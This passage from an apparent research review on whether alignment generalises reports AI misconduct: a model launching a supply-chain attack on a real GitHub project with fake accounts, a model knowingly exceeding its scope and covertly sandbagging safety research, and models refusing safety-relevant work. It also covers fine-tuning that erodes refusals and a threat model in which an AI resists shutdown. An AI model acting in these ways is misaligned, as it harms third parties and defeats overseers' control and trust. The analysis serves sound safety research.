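*h*(*W* + Δ*W*) − *hW* = *h*Δ*W*.

Two questions with similar values of *h* therefore undergo similar changes, even if the same advice doesn't suit both. A question about recordings of birds and one about recordings of families are structured similarly, and their internal states were almost as similar as those of two training questions. When the researchers made the two groups' internal states less similar during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most settings, and the models still learned most of what they could from the training answers.

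Li, Dai and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which misaligned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to their training data, but here the training data were harmless. The wildlife answer included its reasoning, and the model came up with matching reasons for the smart home, so giving a model reasons doesn't guarantee that it will learn when those reasons apply.

The models still had their knowledge of privacy. A few good examples in the prompt almost eliminated the problem in nearly every case, so claim (a) still held after fine-tuning. A general instruction to consider the context was much less reliable. It lowered misalignment on privacy by at most six percentage points and sometimes raised it on the other subjects.

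Adding good examples to the training data reliably reduced misalignment only if they were about the affected subject. For privacy, 50 examples brought misalignment back to its original level, and for gender equality, 25 were enough. Up to 4,000 examples from a general safety dataset, four times as many as the original training examples, did not reliably help. A developer can therefore fix the problem with few examples if they already know which subject is at risk, but they could not tell from the wildlife data that smart homes were at risk.

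The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect on privacy but didn't remove it. The researchers also found the effect with Dolly, a public dataset that developers use. They picked out 391 questions that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions when asked which job applicants to avoid, with older, disabled and immigrant applicants among the options. The test questions were again matched to the training set.

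### Safety training that wears off

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that training on ordinary examples made models easier to talk into answering harmful requests, even when the person doing the fine-tuning didn't intend this. Bakman and colleagues describe later studies of the problem. He and colleagues (2024) found that harmless examples do more damage when the model's internal representations of them resemble those of harmful examples. Xie and colleagues (2025) needed only ten harmless examples to get past a model's refusals. Goel and colleagues (2026) found that training on examples that encourage helpfulness could make models share private information more freely.

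Part of the explanation may be that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, as Xiangyu Qi and other colleagues later argued. A model that opens with "I cannot" will usually refuse, while one that opens with the first step of a recipe will usually finish it. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that "cannot" was among the words on which base and chat models most often disagreed.

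A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a high refusal rate could fall sharply after training on ordinary data. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 99 to 1. The model is then trained on an ordinary dataset, in which almost every reply opens by starting the task. If this makes such openings 100 times more likely relative to refusals for every request, the odds become 99 to 100. The model now refuses harmful requests only about half the time, although no example showed it complying with one.

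If a little training is enough to make a model act on what it knows, as in claim (b), a little more can stop it from doing so. The knowledge probably remains, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning usually added only a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities. Values that a model learned from synthetic documents can also fade during unrelated training.

Several studies have found that developers can limit the damage by mixing safety examples into the new training data. This remedy fails against context confusion, which suggests that the two problems have different causes. Safety examples help when a model has partly forgotten how to refuse. But a model that recommends keeping recordings from people's homes has learned something new, and general safety examples don't show where the new lesson stops applying.

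Some trained behaviour is less fragile than others. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, did little damage to the general conduct of OpenAI's trait-trained model. But a developer can't easily tell from a model's answers how fragile its behaviour is. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman et al., 2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after its next update.

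### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model targeted a real software project on GitHub, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

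The institute then studied whether Mythos 5 had understood what it was doing. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to a certain point in the task, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm, but it frequently attacked when allowed to continue. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

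While working on the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications were invalid. If the model had simply been confused, it should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and concluded that a simulated person was real, but it never did. Every mistake it made about whether a target was real favoured continuing the attack, so the institute calls this motivated reasoning.

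Olmo 3 showed the same gap between judgement and action in the case of Dana and the hospital waiting times, but the gap narrowed when the model reasoned about the stakes before acting. Mythos 5 reasoned at length and used that reasoning to excuse the attack. Asking a model to think first may therefore help only if its thinking isn't already directed at finishing the task.

In the institute's simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Its excuses included that the action was harmless and that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. When a researcher asks a model about harm, one could object that the question draws attention to harm, so the answer shows what the model can recognise when prompted and not what it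 considered during the task. That objection is harder to make here because the judgement and the action came from the same run, with no researcher's question in between.

Both cases call for caution, because the institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its general-release models. Astra's targets were also all simulated, and awareness of this may have affected its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic has also assessed four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

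Claim (a) holds up well in these cases. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, and Astra could recognise the limits of its task, but these abilities failed to guide their behaviour during long tasks. More training in recognising harm would therefore be unlikely to fix the problem.

A model can also hold back when it should either help or refuse openly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that Astra covertly did worse work on safety research, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Some Claude models, by contrast, have refused similar work openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety-relevant research. An open refusal may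 still be a mistake, but it lets the user know that the work hasn't been done.

### Two tests of the same limit

Two tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope gave opposite rankings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would exceed its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, Eastern Eye reports. A developer who ran only one of these tests would therefore judge whether Astra had become better or worse at respecting limits according to which test they chose.

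Differences in the set-up could explain part of the reversal. Another possible reason is that Astra's training covered situations closer to OpenAI's test than to the institute's. To a person, both tests concern the same principle, that an agent should stay within the limits it has been given, but the model may respond to more particular features of each task. The wildlife recordings show the opposite mismatch. People see an obvious moral difference between recording birds and recording families, but the fine-tuned models mostly did not distinguish between the two. Whether behaviour carries over seems to depend on how similar two situations are to the model, which can differ from how similar they are to the person who wrote the training data.

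Signs of a test or a grader can make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it represented a scenario as a test. A visible grader made Hacker Opus behave worse, and Mythos 5 treated the idea of a simulation as permission to attack. The most likely reason is that training had rewarded different behaviour when such signs were present. Sonnet 4.5 had learned from examples of resisting temptation, whereas Hacker Opus had been rewarded for cheating. Developers therefore need to know both whether a model can recognise a test and what it has learned to do in one.

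Later RL can strengthen or weaken the good behaviour that earlier training produced. Astral Codex Ten describes one common view that training on conversations makes a model more aligned, training on automatically graded tasks makes it less aligned, and the result depends on how the two interact. This could explain why Mythos 5 answered direct questions well but acted badly in a long task with a clear goal. But RL does not inherently make behaviour worse, since OpenAI improved behaviour on coding tasks by rewarding good conduct in conversations about health. The effect depends on what is rewarded and on whether the rewards cover the kind of situation the model will later face.

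Newer Claude models have done better in the situation where Mythos 5 failed. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the main reason, the improvement may not carry over to work they believe is real.

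## Should we expect alignment to generalise as well as capability?

Mythos 5 had the skill to attack a real software project when its first plan failed, but its training in good conduct did not stop it. Some researchers expect that ability will generally generalise further than good conduct, and that the gap will widen as models improve. Others expect good conduct to generalise at least as well as ability, because a model has to learn a lot about human values to predict text. Most of these arguments are older than the experiments described so far, so we can now check some of their premises against the results.

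### The sharp left turn

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without training for its most impressive feats. Humans reached the Moon in much the same way, without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares expects the AI's good behaviour to break down at that point, which he calls the sharp left turn. His argument has three steps:

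1. Very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, like arithmetic. Soares calls this an attractor well, since a system that gets close to it tends to slide further in.
2. The well does not determine what the system is aiming for. A good planner can pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls its goal towards what people want.
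3. As the system gets better at planning, it gains reasons to drop trained habits that get in its way. It will usually do better at its goal if nobody shuts it down, for example, so a trained willingness to be shut down works against it.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows objectives in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, because doing so helps with any goal, but it no longer accepts being shut down.

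The second step fits the evidence so far, since the same Llama base model behaved differently after Meta's post-training than after Ai2's. The argument depends mostly on the third step, though, because without it a more capable system could simply pursue its old goals with more skill. If that step is right, trained restraint should weaken as planning improves, especially where restraint gets in the way of the system's goals. Mythos 5's excuses for its attack look rather like an example of this. But newer Claude models did better in the same situation, possibly because they suspected a test.

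Soares said in advance that models answering moral questions as well as other questions would not reassure him. He admits that this makes his view awkward to test, because he expects that people have already seen most of the warning signs. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but he does not specify the levels.

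### Why ability is easier to train than values

Soares says little about how ordinary training would produce this difference. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of models, gives a more detailed account in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), written at Goodfire AI.

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. Bushnaq argues that general ability helps lower almost any loss. If a developer means to train a model on weather data but uses the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model won't learn much about the weather, but it will still gain other knowledge. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a model more capable. Developers can therefore make many mistakes and still get a capable model.

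Good values have no such advantage. Bushnaq imagines a model with human-like empathy made to solve ten million calculus problems in a row. It might spend some of its reasoning on whether this is the best use of its time. A stranger model that cared only about the problems would score slightly better, so training would favour it.

The behaviour that scores best can also differ from the behaviour the trainers intended. If human raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model that disagrees with them loses points. An aligned model probably wouldn't always tell raters what they wanted to hear, so training may select against it even on familiar inputs. Bushnaq also argues, in an earlier version of the argument, that ability is easier to measure than alignment. A model usually has to be good at mathematics to pass a hard mathematics test, but a capable model can pass a test of its values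 by lying.

His last argument is that a trained model can correct its mistakes by seeing their consequences, without any help from the trainers. Suppose a flaw in the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. When the model uses this rule in real work, its code may fail or its simulated bridge may behave oddly in a storm. It can then trace the error back to the logarithm and ignore the rule next time.

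Suppose the raters had a weakness for flattery, and the model learned to value both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices the second desire, it has no reason to treat it as an error, because acting on it doesn't make code fail or a bridge collapse. The model might decide to drop the flattery, but it might equally decide to drop the niceness, since it would choose using the values it already has. Bushnaq allows that a model could want the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

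The argument about loss depends on what developers reward, which they can change. When OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in a small part of its RL, good conduct lowered the loss without reducing ability. Hacker Opus, whose training rewarded cheating, is closer to the case Bushnaq has in mind, but it still behaved well in ordinary conversations, so bad rewards can evidently do less damage than his argument might suggest.

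The argument about self-correction is harder to answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Bushnaq says that a small mismatch in values will tend to persist, not that it will grow. A system with such a mismatch might still act well in most situations, but the same mismatch could do far more harm in a more powerful system.

A model can also correct failures of ability only when it can see them, and it may not be able to see that a ten-year forecast is wrong. A model's moral judgement can sometimes correct its conduct, as Olmo 3's did when it reasoned first. But Mythos 5's reasoning had the opposite effect, so moral judgement is a much less dependable source of correction than a program that won't run.

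### Would a faster learner be easier to align?

Bushnaq's post came from a forum discussion about proposals that rely on "magic" generalisation, such as training a model on things people can check and hoping that its good behaviour extends to things they can't. One participant asked whether humans have a "sauce" that lets them learn general lessons from few examples, and whether alignment researchers should look for it. Bushnaq replied that it probably exists, but that by default it would help only with capabilities. He thinks alignment fails to generalise for reasons that have little to do with needing too much data.

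A reply to Bushnaq accepted that different kinds of training lead to similar abilities but not to similar goals. It added that language models probably represent human values fairly well already, because their training data includes billions of words about them. Learning from fewer examples would therefore improve this representation little, except perhaps by making it less fragile. But models lack a reliable connection between the representation and their actions. Learning from fewer examples would help there, because trainers could check each example more carefully. With 1,000 hours, for instance, experts could spend a minute on each of 60,000 examples or an hour on each of 1,000.

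This is a good answer to the problem of mistaken rewards if the experts can recognise the mistakes. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice support it, since rewriting the answers more carefully mattered far more than adding data. But values would still lack the kind of outside reference that corrects a wrong logarithm. A model that learns more from each good example would presumably learn more from each bad one too, so careful checking would become more necessary as well as more feasible.

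### Alignment by default

The optimistic case assumes that pretraining has already taught a model what people value, so later training only has to point to it. John Wentworth set this out in *Alignment By Default* (2020), though he gave the whole path only about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

Wentworth argues that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could easily find those values in it. Trees would also be hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet neural networks often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as the activity of one neuron. He thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information that matters far from the tree and discards the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference to someone across the valley,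 so a network with limited capacity does better to represent the tree than its molecules. Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would also end up with a simple representation of human values.

The next step is to train on data about what people want. These data are a proxy for people's values, because they also reflect the raters' mistakes and the way the developer collected them. Wentworth hopes that a model will use its existing concept of human values to predict the data, since that is easier than modelling the process that produced them. For this to work, the data must be good enough to single out that concept but too noisy or too few to reveal the process behind them. He warns that such data may not exist.

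A calculation in bits, like the earlier one about weak teachers, shows how this could work. The numbers are invented. Suppose that "do what is good" takes a pretrained model 20 bits to specify, while "do what the raters approve of" takes 60, because the second rule must also describe the raters' biases. Suppose that these biases make 1% of the labels wrong. The second rule predicts the wrong labels, while the first has to store them as exceptions, at a cost of about 0.08 bits per label. The second rule's extra 40 bits therefore pay for themselves after about

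40 / 0.081 ≈ 500 labels.

The simplest rule is to be good when there are fewer labels, but to please the raters when there are many more. If careful checking reduces the errors to 0.1%, the point at which the simplest rule changes moves to about 3,500 labels, which supports the forum reply. But if approval is as easy to specify as goodness, even a few errors are enough to favour pleasing the raters.

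The results from Olmo 3, where moral concepts settled during pretraining, make Wentworth's first step look fairly safe. But he gave the second step only a 10% to 20% chance even if the first succeeded, so treating the first as certain barely changes his overall estimate. His main worry was deception, because people who try different training methods and keep whatever seems to work may end up selecting a system that only looks aligned. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show that someone can be optimistic about the concepts models learn and still be pessimistic about how models will behave.

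### Is judging easier than acting?

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so judgement should generalise further. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults more often fail to achieve good things than mistake bad things for good ones. A reward model can be made by adding a single layer to a pretrained language model, which suggests that the pretrained model already contains most of what is needed to judge outcomes. A reward model can also treat outcomes it is unsure about as bad, usually with little harm, whereas an agent has to explore.

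The small reward model shows that it takes little to draw out judgement, but this seems true of other abilities too. Some corrections that improve a model's mathematics are also tiny, so small size alone is no reason to expect alignment to generalise better than capability. Assuming the worst has a drawback, because an over-cautious model refuses requests it should help with. This approach also relies on the judge identifying when it is uncertain, which Canavan and colleagues found to be a weakness of unsupervised methods.

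The argument depends most on treating alignment as the ability to judge outcomes. It strongly supports claim (a), that the knowledge is in the model, but Mythos 5 showed that a model may not act on its judgement. Millidge recognises part of this gap, saying it isn't fully clear how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits.

### A value function that anyone can query

Matthew Barnett makes a narrower claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's researchers had often said that it would be hard to specify what people value and hard to get an AI to pursue it. Soares had illustrated the first problem with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse has an enchanted broom fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because his instruction left out most of what he wanted. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier, because it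 could judge whether an outcome described to it was good nearly as reliably as an average person could. He said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting something so complicated into its preferences, which are separate from its predictions. Another participant suggested that language models make this easier, because a short instruction to ask GPT what is good now specifies roughly the right thing. A critic responded that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask is just as short but doesn't solve alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, whereas a language model could share the system's knowledge and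 follow its reasoning.

If a developer used such a judge to choose an AI's plans, its reliability would depend on how rare good plans were. Suppose the judge approves every good plan and wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If one plan in 100 is good, about 91% of the approved plans will be good. If the task is so ambitious that only one plan in 100,000 is good, only about 1% of the approved plans will be good. This assumes that the AI isn't looking for plans that fool the judge, a danger that Millidge also raises. Near-human moral judgement may therefore be adequate for everyday requests but fall far short for the tasks that MIRI worries about.

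Some participants also questioned the distinction between predicting people's preferences and caring about them. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real question is whether they will care robustly. That would mean not also caring about something that conflicts with those preferences, applying them correctly in new situations, and keeping them during long tasks. This question is easier to test, since we can tell that Mythos 5 failed the third condition without knowing what it cared about.

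### What human evolution can and can't show

Soares and Bushnaq both compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting food, sex and company. Even when they became clever enough to understand natural selection, they didn't make passing on their genes their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid having children. Bushnaq adds that people do try to correct abilities that no longer suit their surroundings. For example, a student whose adrenaline rises before a mathematics test will try to calm down in order to pass.

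Quintin Pope argues that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution shaped a learning process rather than training brains directly. Each brain then learned for itself from rewards such as pleasure and pain, which do not refer to passing on genes. A modern person is therefore the product of a new training run on different experiences, not an ancient brain placed in a new environment. Fine-tuning and RL, by contrast, directly adjust the weights that produce an AI's behaviour.

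Pope also explains humanity's sudden rise differently, as the result of culture letting people pass on what they learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when a person died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, information would accumulate roughly 100,000 times as fast as through genes. AI developers don't repeatedly throw away nearly all of what their systems learn, so Pope sees no similar source of sudden gains for AI.

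This is a good reason not to treat evolution as a forecast. But it only removes one piece of evidence for a sharp left turn, and doesn't show that alignment will generalise. Soares's argument about an attractor well doesn't depend on the analogy, and Bushnaq uses evolution mainly as an illustration. Pope himself thinks that rapid progress could still come from AIs doing AI research or refining their own training data. He considers the second riskier because it could gradually shift a model away from human values.

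Pope expected existing alignment methods to survive ordinary technical advances, such as more efficient training of the same kind of model. A critic answered that the advances Pope listed were rather small and that larger ones were the real concern. So far, alignment methods have needed a lot of revision. For example, Anthropic had to produce new data because its chat-based safety training did not generalise to agents. This is worse than Pope's examples would suggest but far from the collapse Soares describes.

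### The hopeful reading of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported that training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious, which encouraged some people who had long worried about AI. Clark (2025), in *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*, reposted a comment in which Yudkowsky called the result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". Yudkowsky thought it suggested that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other". If secure code, honesty and kindness are connected inside a model, training on some of them might strengthen the others, so that developers wouldn't have to teach each one separately.

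This reading predicts that the effects of training on narrow good behaviour will also spread. OpenAI later found that training on health conversations improved other conduct too, which supports this. But the connections between traits seem loose, since OpenAI's models ranked very differently from one alignment test to the next. These connections can also depend on context. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the original study, describes a model that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and whose broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. Good traits could be linked in the same way and still disappear together in some situations, much as Hacker Opus's did when it saw a grader.

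Yudkowsky and Soares later became more guarded. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the finding a positive but minor update. It argues that the model's internal direction for "goodness" probably doesn't quite match actual goodness. The direction may give too much weight to social approval, for example. The supplement also cites a Llama model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical. It argues that a superintelligence that pushed hard in such a direction might produce something terrible. It adds that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it, just as light training can make an assistant portray either a virtuous or a vicious persona.

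The first objection is about extremes, so experiments on current assistants can't settle it. The way researchers find such directions gives it some support. Introducing an interview with Betley's colleague Owain Evans, Qureshi explains that researchers compare examples with and without a trait to find a direction that turns the trait up or down. That direction affects behaviour but doesn't capture everything the model understands by a word like "evil". The second objection applies to current models too, because training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's character easily, which is a reason to doubt that its good character firmly controlled its behaviour. Some pessimists go further and see the result as the kind of unpredictable generalisation they had always expected.

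### From knowing to caring

Neither side's main premise is enough to establish its conclusion. A model can know what people value without caring about it, because that knowledge is useful for other purposes. A fraudster, for instance, has to understand honesty well enough to imitate it. Better knowledge makes the right goal easier to specify, but it does the same for similar goals, such as winning approval.

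The pessimists' premise leaves a similar gap. If nothing forces a capable system to care about people, it follows that training could fail to make it care, but not that it will. Nothing in physics pulls a piano into tune, yet tuners can tune one because they can hear each string and a tiny error does no harm. The dispute is therefore about how accurate an AI's values need to be and whether trainers can tell when they are wrong.

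Joe Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about accuracy. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but may still be reliable enough to use. If today's assistants behave fairly well because of a mix of strange drives, he finds it plausible that more powerful ones could too. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only human-like values are safe. It is less reassuring for a system that searches hard for unusual plans, because that search may lead straight to the cases where its strange drives go wrong.

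*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people can still largely understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. The harder task is to make sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) is more optimistic, citing an experiment in which a model could profit from insider trading. Strongly worded instructions for or against insider trading moved its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%, which the post takes as a sign that the model was trying to do what people wanted. That explains misconduct caused by unclear instructions, but not why GPT-6 Astra sometimes knowingly exceeded its permitted scope.

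A more direct experiment would be to give the same alignment training to increasingly capable base models, then measure how much worse each behaves in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. If Millidge is right, this gap should shrink as the base models become more capable. Bushnaq's arguments apply to ordinary training today, so a steadily shrinking gap would count against him. It would not refute Soares, who expects models to keep improving on measures of alignment until the sharp left turn.

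## How much labelled behaviour does alignment still need?

Developers have to decide how much labelled behaviour to collect for their next model before the debate about generalisation is settled. In 2023, Meta reported collecting more than a million human judgements for one family of assistants. In 2026, an experiment at Anthropic used about 2,400 training examples to bring a model close to a released model's score on an alignment audit. This supports claim (b), that a little training can make a model use what it learned in pretraining. But developers also have to find the right examples and check that the resulting model behaves well, and using a smaller dataset doesn't reduce that work proportionally.

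### From thousands of labels to millions

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Another 31,000 prompts needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

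*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta got better results from a small set of carefully written demonstrations than from millions of examples in outside datasets, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. When the team checked 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as those written by people, so they put more effort into comparisons between answers and collected 1,418,091 of them. The reward model was still improving as they added more.

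The number of demonstrations soon stopped limiting alignment, as LIMA's results would suggest, but the number of comparisons between responses still limited it. A reward model learns very little from some comparisons. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched people's preferences on 80.7% of the pairs where they judged one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they saw almost no difference.

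Comparisons also go out of date. As the assistant improved, its responses became less like the ones the reward model had learned from, which can quickly make a reward model less accurate. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the assistant, because it couldn't rely on the reward model to generalise to their responses.

### What developers disclose now

Such counts are harder to find for today's leading models. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the summary must cover the types of labels and the number of data points, but the number can be a general range. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic named no specific datasets and described their data only in broad categories, including data from human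 evaluators and synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* gives a range of "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples" per dataset, which is too wide to show whether developers need less labelling than before.

A developer may use fewer human labels without using fewer labels overall, since a model can apply a written principle to as many cases as the developer wants. Anthropic reports that Claude uses its constitution to write many kinds of synthetic training data, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company also uses the document to rank responses. Anthropic still uses human reviewers, who, according to its notice about model training, judge several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

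### Agents that design the training

Models can also design the training itself. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study at Anthropic covering ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and reward hacking.

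For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and saw the resulting scores before trying again. They could not see the test questions or train on answers from a stronger model. The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the safety gap it closed:

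(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 42.5%.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to draw bad behaviour out of another.

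One of the agents' methods for deception shows why a small dataset can be enough. A small Gemma model had learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but might continue from a passage that named Sydney instead. The agent wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, using the model's own answers to neutral questions. Without such pairs, the model might have learned to ignore any text added to a question, including legitimate instructions. The dataset had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples and mostly taught the model to keep using knowledge it already had, which claims (a) and (b) predict should need little data.

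The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field and had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%.

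The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, including any that scored well by luck. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. In another 30 runs, agents started from one of the human ideas and improved on it freely, but they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at the reported $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200 at $150 an hour.

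Larger datasets did not generally produce better results. For seven of the ten failures, the number of examples had almost no correlation with the score. The median dataset had about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination. The methods differed in other ways, so more data might still have helped a particular method.

The training method seems to have mattered more, at least for sycophancy. Agents that could use any permitted data but only ordinary fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one extra term in the training objective, which kept the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction on the method, agents reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run.

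### What is 15,000 times more efficient?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

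Anthropic called this solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure", but did not say in the announcement what the figure measures or how much data the production procedure uses. If it refers to training examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million (2,400 × 15,000). The study makes a more modest comparison with two published datasets. Tülu 3, an open model family from Ai2, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, about 125 times the number of examples in Sonnet's solution. For Llama 2's comparisons, the ratio is about 590.

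These ratios don't measure how much less data a developer needs to align a whole model. Sonnet's examples targeted ten measured failures, while production training has to cover much more, and Chen and colleagues say their finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The early model had already received some alignment training, which the count of 2,400 examples excludes. Sonnet also picked its best solution using the same audit that produced the 65%, so luck or overfitting to that audit may have raised the score.

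The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive RL on other tasks, which has weakened or removed the effects of some earlier methods. The small-model experiments also had limited checks for side effects. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Their capability check did not catch these drops because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

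The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand well-chosen examples can greatly change measured behaviour, but it doesn't show that the rest of Anthropic's alignment training is unnecessary.

### Where the work goes

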